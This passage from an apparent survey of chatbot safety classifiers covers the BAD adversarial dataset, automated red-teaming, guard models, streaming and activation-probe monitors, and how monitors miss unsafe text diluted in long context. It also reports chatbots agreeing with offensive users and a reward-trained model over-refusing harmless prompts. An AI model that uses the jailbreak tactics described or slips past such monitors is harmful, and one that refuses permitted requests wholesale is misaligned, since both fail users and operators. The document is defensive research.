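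The researchers then filled the same space with repeated copies of the unsafe text. Recall fell by only 18 points, so the main problem is harmless material diluting the unsafe text, rather than length. FastText had the same problem in 2019, when a short reply had too little effect on the average.

Surrounding the unsafe texts with real chatbot conversations had a similar effect. Six guards caught an average of 68.7% of the unsafe texts at 256 words, 44.0% at about 2,000 and 27.3% at about 32,000. A conversation can reach 2,000 words after a few detailed answers. The test is artificial, however, because the unsafe text was unrelated to the conversation around it.

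One remedy is to split the text into chunks of 64 to 512 words, check each separately and flag the whole text if any chunk is judged unsafe. With chatbot conversations as the surrounding text, this raised average F1 from 47.0% to 71.0%. But more chunks mean more chances for a false alarm. If a guard wrongly flagged 1% of safe chunks, each independently, it would flag 47% of harmless conversations with 64 chunks. Chunking can also separate a reply from the question that makes it harmful, so it works better for text that is dangerous by itself than for cases like those in DiaSafety.

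Chen and colleagues also adjusted the parts of each guard model that focus most on unsafe text. This raised F1 to only 59.0% but added little computation, whereas chunking requires processing more text.

Reading the history also takes time. A classifier that rereads the whole conversation after every turn processes 1,275 turns of text over a 50-turn conversation, compared with 50 if it reads only the latest turn. Developers can avoid much of this work by storing the calculations for text the classifier has already read, as Cunningham and colleagues do.

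### Looking for patterns without an attacker

Labelling each reply once and then looking for patterns in the labels takes less computation. In a Microsoft study, *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) use this method for psychological harm such as emotional dependence, which can develop even when nobody is trying to misuse the chatbot. They look for eight behaviours in the chatbot's replies. Four are claims to have consciousness, human experiences, a body or emotions. The others are encouraging attachment, presenting itself as a replacement for people, promising to agree with the user no matter what, and helping to invade someone's privacy.

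A simple classifier first selects replies that may show one of these behaviours, and a language model judges only those. On replies that a person had labelled, the combination averaged 86% precision, 76% recall and an F1 of 79%, slightly better than the F1 of 77% from using the language model on every reply. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the classifier cut calls to the language model by 97.1%.

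Akpinar and colleagues warn against treating a single flag as evidence of harm. A chatbot that once says it is happy to help has probably hurt nobody, but one that repeatedly asks a lonely user to stay may be doing damage. In DelusionEval, a set of longer conversations, flags occurred together and in neighbouring replies far more often than by chance. This supports looking at whole conversations, but the researchers had no measure of what happened to the users, so they couldn't say how many flags should prompt an operator to step in.

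## Attacking the chatbot instead of the classifier

In the 2019 study, breakers attacked a classifier. Even in the fourth round, they added a reply to a conversation between two people, with no chatbot involved. In 2020, Xu and colleagues collected the BAD data by having crowdworkers chat with a bot and try to goad it into an unsafe reply.

In *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (2021), the conference version of their paper, Xu, Ju and colleagues describe BAD as the closest of their test sets to real use. About half the messages come from a chatbot, so an output classifier can be trained on the kind of text it will screen. Chatbots have failings of their own, such as agreeing too readily. When the user in one test conversation called old people gross, BlenderBot agreed. People also behave differently with chatbots. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which people used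 almost 30 times as much profanity with the chatbot Cleverbot as with another person.

### Collecting the conversations

Each conversation had 14 messages, and the worker wrote the first. After each bot reply, the worker guessed what share of the population would consider the reply unsafe. The bots included BlenderBot, several modified versions of it, and DialoGPT.

At least three other workers then labelled every message, including the breakers' own, as safe or as a particular type of offence. A bot's reply counted as unsafe if at least half of all its raters objected to it, or if the breaker thought that at least half the population would. Xu and colleagues gave the breaker's opinion this extra weight because breakers were usually more engaged in the conversation than people who only read it. But the breakers' task was to get unsafe replies from the bot, which gave them a reason to judge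 replies unsafe when others wouldn't.

The finished dataset has 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are unsafe, and bots wrote a third of those. In 79% of the conversations, the bot gave at least one unsafe reply. Bots replied unsafely to about a third of the workers' unsafe messages and to 12.9% of their safe ones, so an input classifier alone would not have prevented every unsafe reply.

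### What made breakers effective

Xu and colleagues used logistic regression to find out what helped breakers succeed. This method estimates how much each factor changes the odds of an unsafe reply while the other factors, including the choice of bot, stay the same. A factor with coefficient *c* multiplies the odds by e^c.

| Factor | Coefficient | Change in the odds of an unsafe reply |
|---|---|---|
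| Each message further into the conversation | 0.14 | +15% |
| Each task the worker has already done | 0.04 | +4% |
| Each task the worker does in total | 0.06 | +6% |
| New instructions | 0.19 | +21% |

(These figures use the labels of the workers who checked the messages.)

Many breakers began by swearing at the bot, which produced data of little use because existing classifiers already catch obvious profanity. New instructions advised them to ask open questions about sensitive topics instead. Breakers then wrote fewer unsafe messages and drew more unsafe replies. The odds of an unsafe reply doubled according to the breakers' own labels but rose by 21% according to other workers' labels, so the new instructions may have changed how breakers labelled replies as well as how they attacked.

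The odds of an unsafe reply rose by 15% with each message, so they were about five times higher for the bot's last reply than for its first. Xu and colleagues believe that workers gradually discovered the particular bot's weaknesses. The workers' own messages also became more offensive, and the bot may have been imitating them. A breaker who gets only one or two messages will therefore miss many of a chatbot's failures.

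Workers who did many tasks were also more successful at drawing unsafe replies. They might have improved with practice, or those who were good from the start might have chosen to continue. To separate learning from self-selection, Xu and colleagues looked only at each worker's first task, before anyone had practised. Workers who would later return were already drawing more unsafe replies, so self-selection was part of the explanation. Learning also contributed, because the odds of success rose with each completed task even after the researchers accounted for how many tasks a worker did in total.

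Letting successful workers return makes data collection more efficient, but it also means that a smaller group of people writes more of the data. Vidgen and colleagues found that a classifier can learn the habits of individual annotators.

### What the BAD data taught the classifier

The table gives unsafe-class F1 on the BAD test set. All the classifiers had also trained on Wikipedia comments, standard data and BBF data.

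| Classifier | BAD data in training | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, with context | none | 48.3 |
| 2020, smaller | none | 61.0 |
| 2020, larger | none | 60.7 |
| 2020, larger | latest message only | 78.3 |
| 2020, larger | with earlier messages | 80.8 |

In this test set, 36% of the messages are unsafe, so a program that flagged every message would score 53.3%. The 2019 classifier scored lower, even though it was trained on adversarial replies in conversations between people.

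Most of the improvement came from training on BAD without context. Xu and colleagues concluded that the adversarial nature of the data matters more than the earlier messages do. Their comparison doesn't show this, because the classifier that scored 60.7% had also trained on adversarial data, the BBF messages. It lacked data from the same source as the test, with the same bots, similar workers and the same labelling rule. Any of these could account for the gain of almost 18 points. To isolate the effect of the attacks, the researchers would have needed a control classifier trained on ordinary conversations with the same bots, much as Dinan and colleagues had trained one on standard data.

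The 2.5-point gain from context is easier to interpret because both classifiers were trained on BAD. Nearly all of it comes from the message just before the reply. On the validation set, F1 was 76.6% with the latest message alone, 80.0% with one earlier message, 80.6% with three and 80.4% with five. A classifier should also get the same amount of context in use as in training, since one trained with three earlier messages scored only 67.9% when given the latest message alone.

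On DiaSafety, which is separate from BAD, the classifier trained on BAD data did better than the one trained on BBF data. This is some evidence that the benefit of BAD data extends beyond the original bots and workers, although the two classifiers may differ in more than their training data.

### Larger collections of attacks

Anthropic collected a much larger set two years later. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers in the United States. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures. After each message, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave workers two chances per message to find a failure. The researchers used these comparisons to train a model that scores how harmless a reply is.

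The workers attacked assistants of three sizes, up to 52 billion parameters. Among assistants trained by reinforcement learning to raise their harmlessness score, larger ones were harder to attack, while the other kinds showed no clear trend with size. The kind that was hardest to attack wrote 16 replies each time and offered only the two with the best harmlessness scores, though it often stayed harmless by being evasive.

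About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. Some saved time by using a template that asked for an insulting term starting with a given letter for a given group, then changing the letter and the group. Workers earned a fixed amount for every five conversations, so they earned more by working quickly than by being original. Ganguli and colleagues had not defined "harmful", and people often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. The kappa for agreement among four raters was only 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 on a yes-or-no scale.

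Although the crowd wrote a large number of attacks, it also missed whole types. Nobody asked for malicious code, even though the models had been trained on Python. Anthropic's staff found they could get harmful replies by asking the assistant to play a malevolent character, but the released data contains no attacks of this type.

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reused the opening questions from Anthropic's attacks. Another model, Alpaca-7B, answered each question several times, which turned 16,851 questions into 99,734 question-answer pairs. More than 70 crowdworkers labelled the pairs under 14 categories of harm. This is an easy way to get unsafe replies, but it lacks the breakers who made BAD's long conversations productive by reacting to what the model had said.

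The annotators judged question and answer together. If someone asks how to steal from a shop and the chatbot replies that theft is illegal and has serious consequences, the exchange counts as safe. Pairs of annotators agreed on 81.7% of the safety labels. Since 55% of the labels were "unsafe", that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.63, which is fairly high for this field, perhaps because requests for help with crimes are easier to judge than insults. Ji and colleagues warn that their annotators had similar cultural backgrounds, so some of the agreement may reflect shared opinions. Developers still use the data. For example, *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) lists 700 BeaverTails prompts among the 14 sources of training data for its safety classifiers.

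### WildGuard and its three tasks

Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WILDGUARD*, trained a 7-billion-parameter guard model to detect harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals. They treat refusal as a separate task because a harmless reply can still be a bad one. If a programmer asks how to kill a Python process, a correct answer and a refusal are both harmless, so a developer who checks only for harm will not notice that the chatbot is refusing ordinary questions.

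Models wrote most of the 86,759 training examples, and about 13% contain prompts from crowdworkers or real users. GPT-4 extracted the jailbreak tactics from real users' conversations with chatbots, and the researchers combined two to seven of them to disguise each adversarial prompt. They disguised harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

Three people labelled each of 1,725 prompt-reply pairs for the test set, WildGuardTest. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.55 for harmful prompts, 0.50 for harmful replies and 0.72 for refusals. The researchers removed items without a majority label and rechecked those on which GPT-4 disagreed with the annotators. The table gives F1 scores.

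| Classifier | Harmful prompts | Disguised prompts only | Harmful replies | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 88.9 | 85.5 | 75.4 | 88.6 |
| GPT-4 | 87.9 | 81.6 | 77.3 | 92.4 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 70.9 | 46.1 | 66.5 | 53.8 |
| Llama Guard | 56.0 | 32.6 | 50.5 | 51.4 |

The Llama Guard models were not trained to detect refusals, so the researchers counted any reply that these models labelled safe as a refusal. The rest of the comparison also favours WildGuard, because the same process generated its training and test prompts. This advantage can be large. BeaverDam, a classifier trained on BeaverTails, had an F1 of 89.9% on BeaverTails replies but only 63.4% on WildGuardTest replies.

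Rao and colleagues also retrained WildGuard several times, leaving out one source of its mostly synthetic training data each time. Real users had written only 1,888 of the prompts, about 2% of the training set, but removing them lowered F1 on ToxicChat by 10.3 points. ToxicChat also consists of real users' messages, so such messages are probably hard to replace with generated ones. Removing the prompts written by crowdworkers lowered average F1 on public tests of harmful replies from 82.4% to 76.4%.

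### Models that attack chatbots

The BAD data also helped researchers automate the breaker. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues used one model to write questions, a second to answer them and a third to classify each answer as offensive or not. They trained the third on BAD. The first two were versions of Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model.

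The simplest attack was to ask Gopher to continue a list of questions to ask someone. It produced 500,000 questions, of which more than 18,000 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply from the chatbot. The researchers then showed the attacking model examples of its earlier questions, favouring the successful ones, or trained it by reinforcement learning to provoke more offensive replies. For comparison, they asked the same chatbot human-written questions from BAD.

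| Author of the questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Overlap between questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, no examples | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Gopher, with examples | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| 7-billion-parameter Gopher, with examples | 13.4% | 36.1% | 33.7 |
| Gopher, mildest reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Gopher, strongest reinforcement learning | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
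| People (BAD) | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

Overlap measures how much wording the questions share, so a lower number means more variety. The most successful attacker was also the most repetitive. Of its questions, 78% contained the word "invisible", such as asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, so a classifier trained on those attacks would mainly learn about invisibility.

Perez and colleagues concluded that people and models find different failures, partly because BAD's questions were offensive much more often than the large Gopher's. But the smaller Gopher wrote offensive questions just as often as people did, so this difference depends on how researchers set up the attacker. The comparison also puts people at a disadvantage, because BAD's workers were attacking other chatbots and the test used only their opening questions, although they did best in later messages.

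A year later, *No Offense Taken* (2023) repeated the method with much smaller models. GPT-2 attacked BlenderBot, and Xu and colleagues' BAD classifier judged the replies.

Automated attacks are faster than manual ones and often more successful. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), they had a higher success rate than manual attacks on most of the challenges where both were tried.

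Success rates can give a misleading comparison of human and automated attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that open competitions attract many beginners, whose failures lower the human average. Programs may also make orders of magnitude more attempts than people, so a program with a lower success rate per attempt is not necessarily the weaker attacker.

Models can now devise attack methods as well as write individual prompts. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a system that chooses from a library of methods. Against Llama 3.1, it succeeded 75% of the time with methods proposed by people, 78% with methods proposed by its own agent, and 82% with both. Combining the methods helped, but the differences are small.

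Newer systems are designed to make attacks less repetitive. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) describes a search that keeps an archive of different kinds of attack, which prevents it from converging on a single successful one. Each attack combines a strategy, such as role-play or an appeal to authority, with a way of encoding the request. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) instead has the attacking model write as different personas.

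Automated breakers can also hold long conversations, as in *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests how chatbots behave as mental health counsellors. Its attacks succeeded against eight models 91% to nearly 100% of the time, and they exposed failures that ordinary jailbreak methods underestimated. Rates this high are a reason to check how the paper defines success, since a strict definition might give much lower ones.

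### What people still find

The same comparisons also provide some evidence for using human breakers. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, people sometimes did better on challenges that needed creative reasoning or a new approach, while programs were better at systematic search. WildGuard's attacks are automated, but they reuse tricks that real users invented. Developers still pay people to attack the classifiers that guard against the most serious harms, sometimes through bounty programmes.

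*Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 15 professional red-teamers, 11 of whom had high hopes for automation but did not rely on the tools available. One argued that recognizing harmful content often takes human thinking. But the interviewees rarely used research about users when deciding which harms to look for, so human testers can also overlook real-world problems.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the whole field. It argues that developers could automate much current testing, and that testers focus on the model and neglect how people use it and how its output affects them. A model can send a million hostile prompts, but a person has to notice that lonely users are becoming attached to a chatbot before anyone writes a test for that. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends automation that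 supports human judgement and helps red-teamers develop their skills.

None of this proves that people find failures that current models can't. A fair test would give people and models the same chatbot to attack, the same budget and the same judge. The case for human breakers is stronger for finding new kinds of harm than for rewording familiar requests, because models produce new wordings faster and in greater numbers.

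### Deciding whether an attack worked

In BAD, several people judged each reply. Automated red-teaming usually uses a classifier or another language model instead, and these judges often disagree. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only 13 used human annotation. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave no definition.

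The researchers then had eight automated judges label the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models under attack. One researcher had labelled 48 of the replies as successful attacks. The judges agreed on 928 replies, mostly obvious failed attacks, but 39 of the 48 successes were among the 112 on which they disagreed.

OpenAI's moderation service missed 35 of the 48 successful attacks and flagged 45 other replies. Many of these false alarms were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons, because the service checked the reply without the question. Llama Guard 3 missed three successful attacks but counted another 20 as successful that the researcher had rejected. A language model with written criteria agreed most closely with the human labels, with a kappa of 0.81.

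The choice of judge could reverse a comparison between chatbots. By the human labels, the attack worked about equally often on Llama 2 (4.2%) and Llama 3 (5.0%). With OpenAI's service as the judge, the rates were 3.5% and 7.7%, while with a classifier from the HarmBench project they were 4.4% and 1.9%. The human labels come from one person, so they are not definitive.

In build-break-fix, a judge's mistakes can also become wrong labels in the next classifier's training data. Wan and colleagues recommend checking the judge against a small set of human labels, which takes far less work than having people write all the attacks.

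## Placing the classifier in the chatbot

The classifier trained on BAD data reached an F1 of 80.8% on conversations with bots. The protection it gives users also depends on which messages it checks and how the system responds to flagged ones. Xu and colleagues therefore built several classifiers into BlenderBot and had people judge the replies.

### One exchange, step by step

A two-stage chatbot handles an exchange like this:

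1. The classifier checks the user's message.
2. If the message passes, the chatbot writes a reply.
3. The classifier checks the reply before the user sees it.
4. If either message fails, the system sends a safe substitute instead.
5. The substitute becomes part of the conversation history, so the chatbot can respond sensibly to whatever the user says next.

In one test conversation, a user said they went to the park to see if they could take people's things. Without a safety classifier, BlenderBot replied that this sounded like a lot of fun. With the BAD classifier in place, the system offered to talk about Cheetos instead. But the classifier did not block every offensive reply. When another user asked BlenderBot for its least favourite country, it said that it lived in the United States and hated it there, and the user saw that reply.

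Xu and colleagues tried two substitutes. One was an apology that began "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say" and thanked the user for sharing. The other was the question "Hey do you want to talk about something else?", followed by a topic picked at random from 1,087 safe ones.

The researchers tested the two substitute replies, an apology and a change of subject, only in versions of BlenderBot trained to give them. Crowdworkers read pairs of conversations and chose the chatbot they would rather talk to at length. They preferred the apologizing version to plain BlenderBot 40% of the time, a statistically significant loss, and the subject-changing version 46% of the time, which could be chance. The researchers chose the change of subject because it gives the user something to talk about. The evidence for this choice is thin, since nobody compared the two substitutes directly.

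Other research is mixed. Xu and colleagues cite one study in which people enjoyed a chatbot more when it answered abuse with an emotional apology than when it avoided the subject. In another, avoiding the subject and using the person's name worked best at preventing further abuse. Changing to a random topic is clearly wrong when someone is in distress, yet one of Xu and colleagues' training examples answers "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" with an offer to talk about Party City, a chain of party shops. They left the question of how to reply to people who mention self-harm for others to study.

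### The test on 180 attacks

The main test used 180 BAD conversations, 30 from attacks on each of six versions of BlenderBot. Each chatbot wrote the next reply, and three people judged it. A reply was acceptable if almost nobody would consider it unsafe. The last column of the table shows how often crowdworkers preferred each system to plain BlenderBot in ordinary, friendly conversations.

| Added to BlenderBot | Acceptable under attack | Most people would object | Subject changes in ordinary chat | Preferred to plain BlenderBot |
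|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.0% | 12.2% | none | |
| Topic classifier | 73.3% | 11.7% | 8.0% | 37% |
| 2019 classifier, with context | 78.2% | 8.4% | 4.9% | 55% |
| 2020 classifier, no BAD data | 87.2% | 3.3% | 2.6% | 45% |
| 2020 classifier and topic classifier | 92.2% | 2.2% | 8.0% | 50% |
| BAD classifier | 94.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 47% |
| BAD classifier and topic classifier | 96.6% | 0.6% | 4.8% | 51% |

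With the BAD classifier, 10 of the 180 replies were unacceptable, and most people would have objected to only one of them. A sample this small leaves a fair amount of uncertainty. The Wilson interval, which works well when failures are rare, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the acceptable share (170/180), *n* is 180, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is roughly 90% to 97%, so the true failure rate on attacks like these could be from 3% to 10%.

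Adding the topic classifier reduced the failures from 10 to 6. Even if it fixed four replies and caused no new failures, a result that lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight, so the test can't show that 96.6% is really better than 94.4%. The difference between the BAD classifier's 10 failures and the 23 failures of the 2020 classifier, which was trained without BAD data, is unlikely to be due to chance.

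That comparison is still biased towards the BAD classifier. Thirty of the test conversations came from people looking for weaknesses in BlenderBot with the older 2020 classifier in place, but none came from people attacking it with the BAD classifier in place. Live attacks on that system might have lowered its score.

A classifier also helped against live attackers during data collection. Xu and colleagues found that 29.4% of plain BlenderBot's replies to breakers were unsafe, compared with 9.9% when the older 2020 classifier screened the conversation. They warn against reading too much into these rates, because the breakers' skill and experience varied over the months of collection.

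### A second classifier for sensitive topics

The topic classifier detects discussion of politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex or relationships. Xu and colleagues trained it on discussions from Reddit communities devoted to these subjects, with other communities as the safe class. The labels are imprecise because people in a religious forum also talk about football. To test the classifier, they had pairs of crowdworkers discuss the topics, which produced 1,811 examples.

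The topic classifier's recall was 88.5% for politics, 86.7% for religion, 79.7% for drugs and 70.8% for medical advice. It was 32.1% for sex and relationships, probably because posts in explicit Reddit forums differ from the way two strangers discuss dating. The safety classifier flagged 9.6% of the same examples, so the two classifiers detect different things.

On its own, the topic classifier also barely reduced the number of replies that most people would object to, from 22 to 21. It raised the share of acceptable replies from 55.0% to 73.3%, but nearly all the replies it prevented were ones that only a minority would have disliked.

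### The price in ordinary chat

In friendly conversations, the BAD classifier caused a change of subject in 0.3% of replies, and the topic classifier in 8.0%. If flags were independent, a conversation with 20 bot replies would have about a 6% chance of at least one change of subject with the BAD classifier and about an 81% chance with the topic classifier.

These rates are approximate because the researchers measured each system on its own set of chats. Those chats must have differed, because the topic classifier alone changed the subject more often than the topic and BAD classifiers together (8.0% against 4.8%), which would be impossible on the same conversations.

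Crowdworkers preferred plain BlenderBot to the version with only the topic classifier by 63% to 37%, the only significant difference among the two-stage systems. The version with both the topic classifier and the older 2020 classifier tied with plain BlenderBot, even though it also changed the subject in 8.0% of replies. Xu and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. They recommended the safety classifier without the topic classifier, mainly because it interrupts much less. This is sensible for a general chatbot, but a bank or a school may reasonably accept the interruptions to keep its chatbot out of politics.

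### Baking safety into the chatbot

Xu and colleagues also tried to make the separate classifier unnecessary. Their method, called baked-in safety, uses the classifier only to prepare the training data. Each training example is a conversation and the reply that the chatbot should learn to give. If the classifier labels the last message or the reply unsafe, the developer replaces the reply with a change of subject. For example, one conversation had a crude remark about an ugly man, answered by "So are you!" The replacement was an offer to talk about paddleboarding. The chatbot then trains on the edited data and runs without a classifier.

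A simpler approach is to delete unsafe training examples, but then the chatbot never learns how to respond to abuse, and chatbots of that time often copied or agreed with what the user said. In an experiment with smaller models, a classifier flagged 6.8% of replies to Reddit conversations after deletion and 0.2% after baking in.

The developer must also decide how often the edited examples appear in training. In one series of BlenderBot models, the chatbot changed the subject in 0.2% of replies to Reddit conversations at the lowest setting and 66.1% at the highest. In friendly conversations the rate never rose above 0.2%, so the models had learned when to change the subject.

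The two baked-in models made by further training BlenderBot gave acceptable replies to 75.6% and 78.3% of the 180 attacks, and a third, trained from scratch, to only 68.3%. The classifiers that had edited the first two models' training data did better when they screened the chatbot's messages directly, at 87.2% and 83.9%. One probable reason is that a two-stage system can catch a bad reply after the chatbot has written it, whereas a baked-in model has to recognize the danger beforehand.

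The ranking was different for openly toxic messages. Xu and colleagues found that, on 180 Wikipedia comments, baked-in models gave acceptable replies 99.4% to 100% of the time and two-stage systems 97.8% to 98.3%. The gap is at most four replies, which suggests that both methods handle obvious abuse well.

### The guard as a training reward

Qwen Team tested a modern form of baked-in safety that uses reinforcement learning instead of edited replies. The small chatbot Qwen3-4B answered harmful prompts, and Qwen3Guard classified its answers. In the first version, a safe answer earned a reward of 1 and any other answer 0. In the second, the reward was a separate model's score for how helpful the answer was, capped at −10 for unsafe answers and −5 for refusals.

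| Training | Safe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 47.5% | 12.9% |
| Reward for safety only | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Reward for safety, helpfulness and not refusing | 86.5% | 5.3% |

Training with the first reward made the chatbot refuse nearly everything. Some of those refusals were correct, since the test contained 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate covers all the prompts, the chatbot refused at least 135 of the harmless ones.

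With the second reward, the chatbot's safe answers were more useful. One prompt asked, supposedly for a thriller, how someone could make a grandmother's fall down the stairs look accidental. The original chatbot invented a rigged staircase and a cover-up. After training, it gave advice on motives, red herrings and consequences without describing a method. The chatbot's safety score depends on the judge, though. The 86.5% comes from a large Qwen model, while WildGuard rated 98.1% of the answers safe.

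### Which layer to rely on

A developer can fix a separate classifier without changing the chatbot. With baked-in safety, fixing a weakness means retraining the chatbot and checking that it hasn't become worse at anything else.

Users can't remove a separate classifier from a hosted service, but they can leave it out when they run an open-weight chatbot, whose parameters anyone can download. Baked-in safety, which is trained into the model, stays in the downloaded file. Further training can remove it, but that takes more skill and effort than leaving out a classifier. Developers of open-weight chatbots should therefore treat the separate classifier as a tool for cooperative operators and build any protection that must remain after release into the chatbot itself.

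### Checking a reply while the chatbot writes it

The 2020 system checked a reply only after the chatbot had finished it. BlenderBot's replies were a sentence or two long, so the wait was short. Current chatbots write long answers and display them as they go. According to *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026), the operator can either hold back the whole answer until the check is done or show it immediately and risk displaying something harmful.

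A streaming classifier checks the reply token by token. Qwen3Guard-Stream adds two small classification layers to a language model, one for the user's message and one for the reply. It processes each new token once instead of rereading the whole reply. It flags a reply only after two unsafe tokens in a row, to avoid reacting to a single odd token.

Labelling the training data is the hard part because people rarely agree on the exact word at which a reply becomes harmful. Qwen Team had several models continue each unfinished reply. They marked a token as the start of the harm if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe and another model judged the text so far to be unsafe. *From Judgment to Interference* takes a more direct approach, with a 2025 dataset of 29,000 prompt-response pairs labelled token by token.

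Qwen3Guard's F1 score is about two points lower on unfinished text than on complete text. In 86% of 813 unsafe replies, it first flagged harm in the sentence that people had marked as the first unsafe one. It was slower on the reasoning that some chatbots write before they answer, where it detected the harm within the first 128 tokens about 67% of the time.

Kavumba and colleagues built a classifier called StreamGuard that predicts where a reply is heading. An unfinished sentence such as "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, so a classifier that looks for harm already on the page may pass it. For each unfinished reply in the training data, the researchers generated 16 continuations, four from each of four models. They scored each continuation for harm from 0 to 1 and used the average as the target:

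predicted risk = (score 1 + score 2 + … + score 16) / 16

If 12 continuations score 1 and the other four score 0, the target is 0.75. An ordinary opening such as "The" gets a low target even when the actual reply was harmful, because most of its continuations are harmless.

On the same 813 replies, the largest StreamGuard raised a flag by the end of the marked sentence in 92.6% and missed 4.9%. The largest Qwen3Guard-Stream, in strict mode, did so in 89.9% and missed 7.9%, about 24 more replies than StreamGuard. However, all the replies were unsafe and a flag on the first word counted as on time, so a program that flagged every reply at the first word would have scored 100%. A separate test on harmless replies that resemble harmful ones suggests that neither classifier relied on such over-blocking, since StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5% and Qwen3Guard 4.6%. StreamGuard's advantage therefore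 seems real but small.

### Reading the chatbot's activations

A second model that reads every token takes computing power. AERIC avoids most of this computation by using the chatbot's hidden states, also called activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes earlier research in which small classifiers of this kind, called probes, often detected problems sooner and with less computation than classifiers that read text.

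*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model. The probe has only about 350,000 parameters. At each token, it compresses the activations from selected layers, combines them with a running memory of the conversation, and outputs a harm score.

The researchers trained the probe on over a million labelled chunks of conversation. Labelling chunks instead of whole conversations lets the probe distinguish a harmful request from the refusal that follows it. The probe's score should rise during the request, fall if the chatbot refuses, and rise again only if the chatbot later starts to help.

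With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of difficult harmless conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text caught 72.7%. The probe had an advantage because its training labels were made by the same process as the test labels. It slowed the chatbot's output by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, though it needed an extra GPU.

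Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks on Beam. The share that succeeded fell from 8.27% to 0.56% if every attack flagged by the end of the reply counts as blocked. That is optimistic for a service that displays text immediately, because a flag on the last line comes too late. The attackers also didn't face the probe, so they had no reason to look for ways around it.

A probe works only with the chatbot whose activations it was trained on, so each new chatbot needs a new probe, while a text classifier can be reused across chatbots. This makes probes attractive mainly to companies that run their own models at a scale where a second large model would be expensive.

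### What to do after a flag

A streaming classifier can interrupt a reply halfway through, when a stock apology would look strange. Qwen Team instead had the chatbot try again, combining Qwen3Guard-Stream with a method called CARE, which holds back the latest 40 tokens. If the classifier flags them, the system discards the unsafe text, has the chatbot reflect on the problem and lets it continue differently, up to five times.

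This raised the share of safe answers from Qwen3-4B from 47.5% to 85.7%, and users waited for about 70 extra tokens on average. Training the same chatbot with the mixed reward gave about the same result, 86.5%. When the chatbot reasoned before answering, training did better, at 83.4% against 72.0%. A separate layer therefore does not always have the large advantage it had in 2020. Developers can also combine the two approaches by adding a streaming classifier to a chatbot trained with the mixed reward.

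Another option is a partial answer, which gives general information but leaves out the details that would make it dangerous. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how people react to partial answers. Each of 480 participants read eight exchanges with a chatbot and imagined having an innocent or a malicious reason for the request. For example, they might want classic jokes for a coffee-table book, or jokes they could rework to offend a particular group. The replies included "I can't answer that", explained refusals, changes of topic, partial answers and full compliance.

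Zheng and colleagues found that partial answers reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. People's reactions depended heavily on the type of reply and hardly at all on the imagined motive. Nine current chatbots rarely gave partial answers unprompted, and the reward models used to train chatbots tended to score partial answers too low.

These results concern how people felt, and participants also liked full compliance with malicious requests, so developers can't rely on user satisfaction to decide what a chatbot should withhold. The study's partial answers were deliberately vague and never mentioned that anything was missing. That may spare someone's feelings, but a person asking about a drug interaction needs to know that the answer is incomplete. A better version would give the general information and state what it leaves out. The system also has to check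 each partial answer like any other reply, whereas a developer can approve a stock apology once.

Operators can also pass the conversation to another model, as Anthropic does with flagged biology requests to Fable 5. This makes false alarms less harmful, because a student with a harmless question still gets an answer. It protects against misuse only if the second model can't give the dangerous help, so the operator has to test that model on the same requests.

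## Thresholds and retraining on real users' conversations

A classifier that does well on a test set can do badly on live traffic, even when nobody is attacking it. Real users write differently from crowdworkers, and a much smaller share of their messages is unsafe. The operator therefore has to choose a threshold that suits the service's traffic, and retrain the classifier as that traffic changes.

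### How classifiers did on real messages

For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected messages that people typed into a public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023. They used only the first message of each conversation. They used Perspective API to screen out many messages that were almost certainly harmless, and four researchers labelled the others. Of the 10,166 messages in the finished set, 7.1% are toxic, and about a quarter of those are jailbreaks.

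The researchers then tested existing moderation services and several versions of RoBERTa, each trained on a different dataset.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 90.9% | 2.7% | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 84.3% | 11.7% | 20.6% | 10.5% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw's online comments | 57.1% | 19.0% | 28.4% | 4.7% |
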